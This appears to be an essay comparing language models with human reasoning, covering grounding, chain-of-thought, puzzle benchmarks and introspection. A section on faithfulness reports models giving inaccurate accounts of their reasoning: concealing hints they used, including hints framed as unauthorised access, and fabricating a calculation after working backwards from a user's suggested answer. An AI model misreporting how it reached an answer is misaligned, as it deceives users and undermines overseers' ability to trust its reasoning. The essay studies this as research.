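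Robot control provides the strongest case that a model's words can connect to the world. Some newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language, and the robot's position and movements together. Training keeps the internal states that help the robot act successfully, for example by closing its gripper on a cup, so the function of those states depends on the cup. A language model that only passes commands to a separate walking machine gains little of this connection.

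Floridi and colleagues reply that even a robot only processes data from its sensors and has no experience of the world. This argument seems to rule out human experience too, because a human brain also receives only signals from the eyes and skin. They might answer that people consciously experience what the signals convey, but then what the robot lacks is consciousness, which no camera or gripper would supply.

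### Meaning to say it

Sperber's Lisa only half understands her teacher's statement that there are male and female plants, but she might repeat it to her mother at dinner. She could hardly explain it, so she comes close to parroting in the ability sense. But her words are still about plants, because she learned them from her teacher, whose knowledge came from botanists. She also wants her mother to know about the plants, so she isn't parroting at all in the intent sense.

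A chatbot that writes the same sentence can reasonably be said to be writing about plants, because its words are connected to plants through the same botanists. That weakens one part of the charge, that its words have no connection to their subject. But it doesn't show that the chatbot wants anyone to know about plants. Lisa had her own wish to tell her mother, even if she borrowed the word's reference from other people.

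People can reasonably take words to be about something even when nobody meant to say them, and this can have practical consequences. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. The passenger had reason to take the words as being about Air Canada's refunds, and they were false, but nobody at the airline had meant to say them.

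## Whether reasoning step by step changes what a model does

People who compare language models with human thinking often treat a direct answer as fast thinking and a chain of thought as slow thinking. In *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, Reese (2023) describes chatbots as fast by default but able to slow down and work through a problem in steps. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used a model's "no reasoning" and "high reasoning" settings as stand-ins for System 1 and System 2, though they claim only that the behaviour is similar. If the comparison holds, critics could be right to call a model's quick answers parroting but wrong to say the same of answers it works out step by step.

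### Time, effort and memory

The comparison with fast and slow thinking works for time, since a model that writes 2,000 tokens before it answers takes much longer than one that writes three. It works less well within a quick answer. People slow down slightly when two answers compete, but a standard model puts every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is 2 + 2 or the bat-and-ball problem, so it can take longer over a harder question only by writing more tokens.

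Slow thinking also takes effort, which people can feel and often avoid. A model's "effort" is a number of tokens, and users can often set it in advance. Halimeh and colleagues say that models, unlike people, don't shift between fast and slow thinking on their own. That seems too strong for reasoning models, which tend to write more on harder problems, at least up to a point.

The comparison is weakest for working memory, which Evans and Stanovich use to define slow thinking. People doing a sum in their heads have to remember the intermediate results, but a model can look back at the ones it has written. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compares this to a person using a notepad. A chain of thought is therefore more like working on paper than like thinking hard, and people use paper largely to spare their working memory.

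### Tracking a ball under five cups

Written steps also let a model compute more. For example, a model might have to track a ball under the first of five cups in a row while someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 4 and 2. If the model writes down the ball's place after each swap, it will write "3, 4, 4, 2", and it can work out each place from just the previous place and the next swap.

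A model that answers at once has to process the whole list in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. It could save layers by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, so that 8 swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. But a long enough list would still need more rounds than the layers allow. No known method takes the same number of rounds for lists of any length, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

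Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps expand the range of problems solvable by transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Not the cup game at every length, if the usual conjecture is right |
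| About log *n* (10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | The cup game, and anything else that requires tracking a fixed set of possible states |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

These results are about what a network could do with ideal values, and training may not find those values. The proofs that steps help also assume a slightly modified design, and a chain of *n*³ steps would usually be far too long to run. Still, they show that a written step can do real work. In the cup game, the model needs the "4" in the middle to find the "2" at the end. (Whether a particular model's written steps are the ones that led to its answer is a separate question.)

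### "10 cents" from a machine

Hagendorff and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 150 new problems similar to the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave after 60 days, and the task is to work out when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. They also gave similar problems to 455 people.

| | Right | Tempting wrong answer |
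|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| A late version of GPT-3 | 5% | 80% |
| The same, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 95% | 0% |
| The same, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave answers that made no sense, such as "a lot". GPT-3 handled the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answers, and writing out steps improved its answers. By 2023, GPT-4 usually wrote out steps but hardly needed them. Its direct answers were right far more often than people's, so a model's direct answer isn't necessarily the tempting wrong one.

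GPT-4 may have seen many such puzzles in training. To show what exposure can do, Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved examples before its questions. On problems like the one about the bats, seven examples raised its score from 12% to 92%. But a model could get these right by learning to subtract one from the number of days. It would then fail if asked when the cave was a quarter full, since the answer is 58.

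GPT-4 correctly answered 88% of questions like the one about Moses and the Ark, compared with 26% for people. Memorization is a less likely explanation for this success because these questions vary much more.

### A horse called Friday

Later researchers altered familiar puzzles to see whether the answers would change too. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the puzzle because Monday comes three days after Friday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

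The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions, while people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, the models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

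This is good evidence of recitation, but it doesn't show that only machines recite. Few of the participants seem to have known the riddles, since the researchers excluded only eight of 600 answers for that reason. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also blurt out the horse's name, just as some of the Mechanical Turk workers gave the price of the ball when the question was about the bat. The question "How is that possible?" also prompts people to look for a trick. The models all ran without extended reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether written steps would have helped.

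*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The models did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's stock solution when it no longer applied. Prompting them to reason in a structured way reliably helped, but they still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

One question that circulated in early 2026 was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, and the model never gave that answer. When the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Telling it what car the user had and where the car was parked raised the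 score only to 30%. Presumably a written goal such as "get the car washed" helps because it is then part of the text the model uses to generate its recommendation.

The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt, though. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts when it had only those instructions. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt written for a commercial product, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one such prompt and six of 20 with another.

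### Stopping a first answer

*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) calls language models "System 1 machines by design", which suggests that a model, unlike a person, can't think "10 cents" without saying it. But the paper's evidence concerns gender bias in networks of related words. In people, networks based on definitions and categories showed less bias than networks based on free associations, though in two small models this difference was not consistent. The "human" definitions came from WordNet, a database that experts compiled, so the study partly compares careful lexicographers with small chatbots.

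In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for a first answer inside a single pass. Like Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, they read a prediction from every layer, not just the last. When asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before Springfield. On questions like this, a mid-sized model favoured the big city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. The smallest model favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest favoured the right one.

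So a better answer can replace a tempting one before the model has written anything. This is closer to De Neys's account, in which fast thinking produces both answers, than to the idea that slow thinking is needed to produce the better one. But the pattern depended on the task as well as the model's size. When the models judged whether arguments were valid, their preferred answer shifted no more on items where belief and logic conflicted than on other items. The method is also indirect, because middle layers don't normally produce words.

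Chandra Sripada distinguishes fast from slow thinking differently, using conflict tasks such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, as Sutton explains in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*. For models, he distinguishes automatic responses from responses that draw on patterns in the prompt. A model can produce either kind without writing out any steps.

A model that writes out its steps can still give a bad answer. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 avoided it 27.1% of the time and, another 44.0% of the time, pointed out the problem but carried on with the plan. Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already caused a model to fail,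 so these figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. But a model that writes that the spoon has holes and then calculates how many trips to make misses a simple consequence of its own words, which is parroting in the ability sense, at least on that occasion.

Checking can fail too. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model that, without written thinking, broke the rules of a puzzle at move 23, continued for 40 more moves, and announced that it had finished. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models wrote trick questions, explained what was wrong with any bad ones, and tried again with their own advice available. The paper reports that they still failed systematically.

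More reasoning can also make a model easier to influence. Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 AI agents shop for groceries on a simulated website. With more reasoning, the agents were less likely on average to be swayed by a preselected product but more likely to be swayed by social influence. The second effect appeared mostly in the smaller models.

### Between fast and slow

People can reason in ways that fall between a snap answer and careful thought. In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman had 162 people learn how five lights in a chain were connected. Each light either always matched its neighbour or always did the opposite. The participants practised only with neighbouring lights, then had to predict any light from any other. Half of them had five seconds for each prediction.

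Prystawski and Goodman expected the hurried group to give up on reasoning about distant lights and guess, while still doing well on neighbours. Instead, time pressure lowered accuracy at every distance. They concluded that people still went through the chain step by step but made more mistakes at each step. If the chance of a mistake at each step is *e*, the chance of a right answer after *n* steps is

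$$P = \frac{1 + (1 - 2e)^n}{2}$$

because two mistakes cancel out. With a 10% chance of a mistake, someone would be right 90% of the time about a neighbour and 70% about a light four steps away. With 20%, the figures would be 80% and 56%.

The group without a time limit typically answered in 3.5 seconds and the hurried group in 2.5, so neither thought for long. The task also had no tempting wrong answer, so the results don't conflict with the bat-and-ball experiments. The results show that "fast" can mean doing the same steps less carefully.

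To model this, Prystawski and Goodman trained small language models on the same task and took each prediction from an earlier layer than usual, so the models went through the same steps with less computation for each one. A chatbot's reasoning setting instead mainly changes how many tokens the model writes, but neither change switches a model between two kinds of thinking.

### The Apple puzzles

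The biggest public argument over written reasoning began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a paper that seemed to show it breaking down. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder a little at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
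- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- River Crossing: ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On easy puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

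The most telling result on parroting comes from comparing two puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the models were running out of output tokens. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At about ten tokens a move, that is about 328,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen also pointed out that models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

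According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke and full of errors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who defended the Apple paper, made the same point in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the reply's objection that some puzzles were impossible was correct. Under the general rule in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), at most five pairs can cross the river in a boat that holds three people. Apple's revised paper dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles and any Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks.

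Lack of room to write doesn't explain the main result. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain it either, because DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on eight disks when the researchers turned that randomness off.

However, even a low error rate compounds over a long puzzle. A solver who gets each move right 99% of the time will finish a 31-move puzzle without error about 73% of the time, but a 255-move puzzle only 8% of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives three reasons why some puzzles are harder for models to learn: this kind of compounding, the number of possible moves, and how much of the puzzle each move depends on. A sharp drop in scores therefore needn't mean that the model has stopped reasoning. But compounding doesn't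 explain the early failures on River Crossing or why the models wrote less. Shojaee and colleagues also didn't test people, many of whom would surely lose their place in 255 moves.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote one that worked. Lawrence Chan, who criticised the Apple paper in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, asks why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that chatbots normally have. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They are right about this program, which appears in many textbooks. But listing 255 moves by hand mostly tests bookkeeping. A better test of understanding would change the rules, for example by letting disks move only between neighbouring pegs. Three disks then take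 26 moves instead of seven, and the usual program no longer works.

Apple's paper suggested that models might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The matrix multiplication proof of November 2026 makes that hard to believe as a general claim about AI, since a single wrong step can ruin a proof. The narrower finding, that the models of early 2025 made mistakes in long routine procedures, still holds.

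### When imitation is enough

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model can reason by imitating how people think out loud. On their view, reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and it can consist entirely of behaviour. They accept that earlier models could fairly be called stochastic parrots, but they want to drop the metaphor because reasoning models, unlike parrots, use what they have written to correct themselves.

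Simulating a process can mean carrying it out. A simulated addition produces a usable sum, even though a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Likewise, a model that imitates someone tracking the ball in the cup game is tracking the ball. Training on checkable tasks also goes beyond imitation, because it can reward steps that no person would have written.

Kempt and Lavie compare this simulated reasoning to people's fast thinking, although it is usually compared to slow thinking. They mean the way people solve practical problems from experience without grasping the principles, as most of us do most of the time. This describes some human thinking reasonably well, but it again groups the fire lieutenant's skill with habits and lucky guesses.

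Ned Block's imaginary machine, which replies from stored conversations, is a problem for Kempt and Lavie's definition because it would behave perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons. They could reply that the machine has no intellectual capacity of its own, but then behaviour isn't enough to show that a system reasons, and we have to ask how it produces its steps.

Others object that a system that only imitates the form of reasoning will fail when a problem merely looks like the ones it knows. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whom Kempt and Lavie discuss, argue that people have expectations about what causes what, while a model has only patterns in data. For example, someone who knows what a car wash does won't leave the car at home when going to one. Kempt and Lavie concede much of this. They call simulated reasoning brittle, say that it lacks grounding and common sense, and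 note that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

Reasoning that fails on some problems can still be reasoning. The Korean physics students could solve hundreds of textbook problems and still misunderstand basic mechanics, but nobody would say they had solved them all without reasoning. A model can also fail when it has the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that models could often state the fact they had failed to use when asked about it outside the original task. The objection is a good reason to test a model on each kind of problem before relying on it, but it doesn't show that written steps are always mere imitation.

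But Kempt and Lavie go too far in saying that reasoning models make the parrot metaphor "moot". Solving problems and correcting mistakes count against parroting in the ability sense, but Bender's metaphor was mainly about words that nobody means, and Kempt and Lavie themselves say some reasoning doesn't require intention.

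## Whether people and models can report how they reached an answer

A pupil who says she got 95 for 36 + 59 by "carrying the one" may be describing what she just did or repeating what her teacher says about sums. People learn many of their explanations from others, so an explanation can itself be recited. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a sincere but false account of why they did or said something. The false reason is usually sensible, so it convinces the speaker as well as the listener.

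People often can't say how they reasoned. They overestimate how well they can explain even a zip, which they can take apart. Yet both sides of the parrot dispute use explanations as evidence. A chatbot's defenders may conclude that it reasoned its way to an answer because it sets out sensible steps, while critics may conclude that it never reasoned at all if researchers find that it used other steps. Both conclusions assume that anyone who reasons can say how they did it.

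### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, possibly because shoppers like to look along a row before choosing. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

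In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. But when the researchers asked why they had said "Tide", the students said they liked the box or their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in these studies were judging what would plausibly make someone act that way, often using explanations supplied by their culture, rather than looking back at what had happened in their minds. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had women read a long job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated with the real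 effects at 0.94 for ratings of intelligence, but at −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other participants, who never saw the application, guessed what such details would do. Their guesses were just as accurate for intelligence and about as inaccurate for liking. Each correlation covers only five details, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that people's reports were accurate where common sense was accurate.

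The stocking survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admit that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A shopper who said "this pair feels softest" may also have been telling the truth. If the last pair seemed softest because of its position, she knew why she chose it but not what made it seem softest. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics who cite the survey are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report.

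### The wrong photograph

The stocking survey also can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about their reasons, since some would have picked the right-most pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a method that could show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

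People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. Some defended the wrong face with reasons that could apply only to that face, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs just as confident and detailed as those for genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

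However, people can notice a swap without objecting to it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 41 people and pairs of colour photographs, and swapped the picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30, and wrongly picked very few others. Their pupils had widened even at swaps they said nothing about. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway.

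Someone who knows the picture is wrong and makes up a reason for choosing it is playing along, not confabulating. Some participants in the 2005 study may have done this. But that study also questioned people afterwards and found that few had noticed the swap, and its card trick gave them less reason for suspicion than a computer making eight errors. Choice blindness probably happens, but less often than the 2005 figures suggest.

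### Choosing a home to rent

People can be good at reporting their reasons when what influenced them was in plain view. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the real weights from their choices. On average, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a similar study about films, the correlation was 0.57. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

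Common sense doesn't fully explain this accuracy. Other participants saw every choice somebody had made and earned money for guessing the weights correctly, but their guesses were less accurate than that person's own report. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance. Older studies had assumed that everybody weighs all the features and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people did, so those studies may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

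The setting made it easier for people to report how they chose, because the features were listed on the screen and the researchers had told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were given no such instruction, and few people would think of the stockings' position on a table as one of their features.

The timing of a report also matters. In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people can report what passes through working memory, especially if they think aloud while they work. Someone multiplying 38 by 7 can truthfully say "210" when they reach 30 times 7. But in Nisbett and Wilson's example, someone asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name can only say that it just came to them.

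### Carrying the one

Researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits, so the model doesn't have to carry.

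When asked how it got 95, though, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them. Next-token training would score its answers and its explanations separately, so it would not penalise a mismatch between them.

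The tracing may have missed part of the computation, but if the account of the two paths is roughly right, Claude's explanation was false in the same way as a shopper's remark about the weave of a stocking. Whether to call it confabulation depends on whether a model can be sincere, which is part of the dispute over intent. Claude was reciting the school method only as a description of its own computation. It wasn't parroting the method in the ability sense, since it can write out the steps and apply them to a new sum.

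To add 36 and 59, many adults would add 36 and 60 to get 96, then subtract 1. They could usually report these steps because they briefly held the 96 in working memory. Claude never wrote out its estimate or last digit as steps, so it couldn't reread them in its text.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Claude described its addition after the fact, whereas a reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it answers. Researchers call this written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and they often test this by giving the model a hint. In a typical version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions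 the professor.

The best-known study of this kind was published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The order reversed for hints that presented the answer as something the model had accessed without authorisation. Claude mentioned these 41% of the time and R1 19%.

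Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar experiment on people, which Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, and only after persistent questioning. One psychology professor instead reported imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless one. The tasks are too different to compare the rates closely, but people, too, commonly fail to mention a hint.

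Newer research suggests that how often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a test in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single acknowledgment rate for a model can therefore be misleading.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a model correctly rules out two of four options, then uses the professor's opinion to choose between the others. If it writes down only how it ruled out the two, its account omits something important, but the steps it wrote still helped produce the answer. A model can also mention a hint that made no difference. To find out whether the written steps matter, researchers can cut them short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer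 changes.

Models also invent reasons when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that a model may answer "yes" when asked whether one thing is larger than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse in a separate conversation, giving a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but still did it.

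The same model can report the steps it used on one problem and make up steps on another. In Anthropic's experiments, when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it actually computed the square root of 64 as a step. In a harder problem, the user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and suggested that the answer was 4, though the correct answer is 3. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by five. The researchers found that it had worked backwards, getting 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by five.

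### Macbeth looks for a condo

Models can sometimes report accurately on processes they never wrote down. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on GPT-4o much like the one about rented homes. They made up 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random preferences about five features. Macbeth might care a lot about high ceilings and dislike large rooms. They trained the model on 50 choices by each character, but never on a description of the preferences.

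The model's new choices as these characters then closely followed the preferences. In separate conversations, where it couldn't see those choices, it reported how much weight it gave to each feature. These reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without the training. Training it to report accurately for half the characters raised the correlation to 0.74 for the other half.

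Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the model looked inward. It may have learned facts about Macbeth as a character and used them both to choose for him and to describe how he chooses. But training the model to report preferences also improved its reports of preferences it had before the experiment, so it learned something more general than facts about 100 invented shoppers. The result also suggests that language models need not always give false accounts of how they reached an answer, as Claude did with its addition.

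In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether anything seemed unusual. In some circumstances, models detected the insertion and named the concept. Conversation alone couldn't have shown this, because a model that had only read about introspection could talk about it just as well. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude can describe some of its internal representations when asked what it is thinking about, but is less able to report others. Something similar seems true of people, who can easily report the 96 in a mental sum but not the search for a maiden name.

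### Before the answer or after it

Children usually learn to carry the one and to describe doing it at the same time. If a child says "carry the one" but forgets to do it, she gets the wrong answer and the teacher corrects her, so her description has a good chance of matching her method. Adults' reasons for liking a party or a pair of stockings are rarely checked this way, because nobody else can see what caused the liking. Claude's account of its mental addition is more like these reasons than like the child's description. But researchers can compare that account with the model's internal workings in more detail than a brain scanner allows for a shopper's explanation.

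When a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, as in the cup game, at least some of those steps must contain information it needs. In August 2025 the evaluator METR repeated the hint experiment with harder hints, which a model had to work through before it could use them. The models almost always wrote that they were using the hint. An easy hint such as "the professor says C" needs no written work, so a model can use it without mentioning it. People's explanations differ in the same way. A shopper explains a choice after making it, while someone thinking aloud through a long multiplication needs the numbers they say to reach the answer.

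People and models can make good decisions and still explain them in ways that are completely false. Klein's fire lieutenant, who ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed, credited extrasensory perception. Klein had to question him closely to learn that the room had been unusually hot and quiet, which more likely prompted the order. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) found that language models choosing settings for a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a processor, often chose settings that worked but were wrong about why. In a second task, adjusting the training settings of a neural network, the models more often diagnosed a problem correctly than fixed it. Two tasks are too few to show how common either pattern is.

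Claude calculated 95 by combining two paths, one that estimated the sum and one that found its exact last digit, even though it said it had carried the one. If it had described the two paths correctly, it might still have been reciting, since Anthropic's account of them is now on the web, where later models can learn it.

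## The argument that people do it too

People recite physics they can't apply, miss trick questions they know the answers to, and sincerely give false reasons for their own choices. Defenders of language models use findings like these to answer the charge of parroting. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of what people say comes from learned patterns of words.
2. We credit those people with thought anyway.
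3. Language models produce text in the same way.
4. So producing text in this way is no reason to deny that models think.

The reasoning is valid, because a single counterexample defeats a general rule. Whales disprove the claim that nothing living in the sea is a mammal, but they don't show that herring are mammals. Likewise, one person who thinks while talking from learned patterns disproves the claim that nothing that talks this way can think. Even if all three premises are true, the argument only removes one reason for denying that models think, and gives no reason to believe that they do.

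### One word for two failings

The premise that people talk from learned patterns is true, in a weak sense, of everything anyone says. Darwin, for example, had to learn which English words go together before he could write *On the Origin of Species*. In a stronger sense, the premise means that people's talk comes from learned patterns alone. Critics of language models object only to talk of this kind, and nobody has measured how much everyday talk is like this.

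The argument also switches between the two senses of "parroting". A student who says "heat conduction" without understanding it is still trying to tell the teacher something, so cases like this address only the criticism about ability.

To answer Bender, a defender of this argument would need examples of people who talk without intending to communicate. Someone talking in their sleep comes close, and so does the brain-damaged woman who answered a question about a rose with a line of verse. But in the few cases where people do parrot in the intent sense, we don't think they mean what they say.

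The premise that models produce text "in the same way" as people is also vague. Both may be predictors, but a predictor could be reciting or working something out. Their answers are roughly alike in that both recite on some topics and apply rules to new cases on others. This likeness is a good reply to anyone who says that models only recite. But the evidence that models can follow the rules of an invented language is also a good reply, and it doesn't depend on whether people ever recite.

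### What people get credit for

We believe that people can think despite their recited remarks, because we have other evidence. When a neighbour says "Turned out nice again", we already believe the neighbour can think, because they once fixed our boiler and remembered that our daughter had an exam. We also know that they have the same kind of brain as everyone else we know who thinks.

A model that gives the stock answer to an altered riddle deserves the same allowance, because that failure doesn't rule out other abilities it may have. But the argument that people do it too isn't evidence that the model has those abilities, so someone still has to test for them.

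In people, one ability is a reasonable guide to others. Someone who can explain the tides, for example, can usually read a bus timetable. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) warn against assuming the same of AI. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with surprising errors that few people would make. They argue that such an error doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has broad abilities. A model that can prove a theorem may still fail to plan a trip to the car wash, so users have to test that ability separately.

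### The same likeness, turned around

Hanson and Constantin noticed the same likeness but drew the opposite conclusion, that fluent talk is weak evidence of thought in anyone. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had applied the question to people decades earlier: "The real question is not whether machines think but whether men do."

How much a fluent text should change our minds depends on a ratio:

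$$\frac{P(\text{fluent text} \mid \text{the writer understands})}{P(\text{fluent text} \mid \text{the writer does not understand})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of job applicants who understand the work write a fluent letter about it, and only 20% of the others do. A fluent letter then makes the odds that its writer understands the work four times higher. If chatbots allow 80% of the others to write one too, a fluent letter no longer changes those odds. The employer then has less reason to be impressed by any fluent letter, including letters from people who have never used a chatbot.

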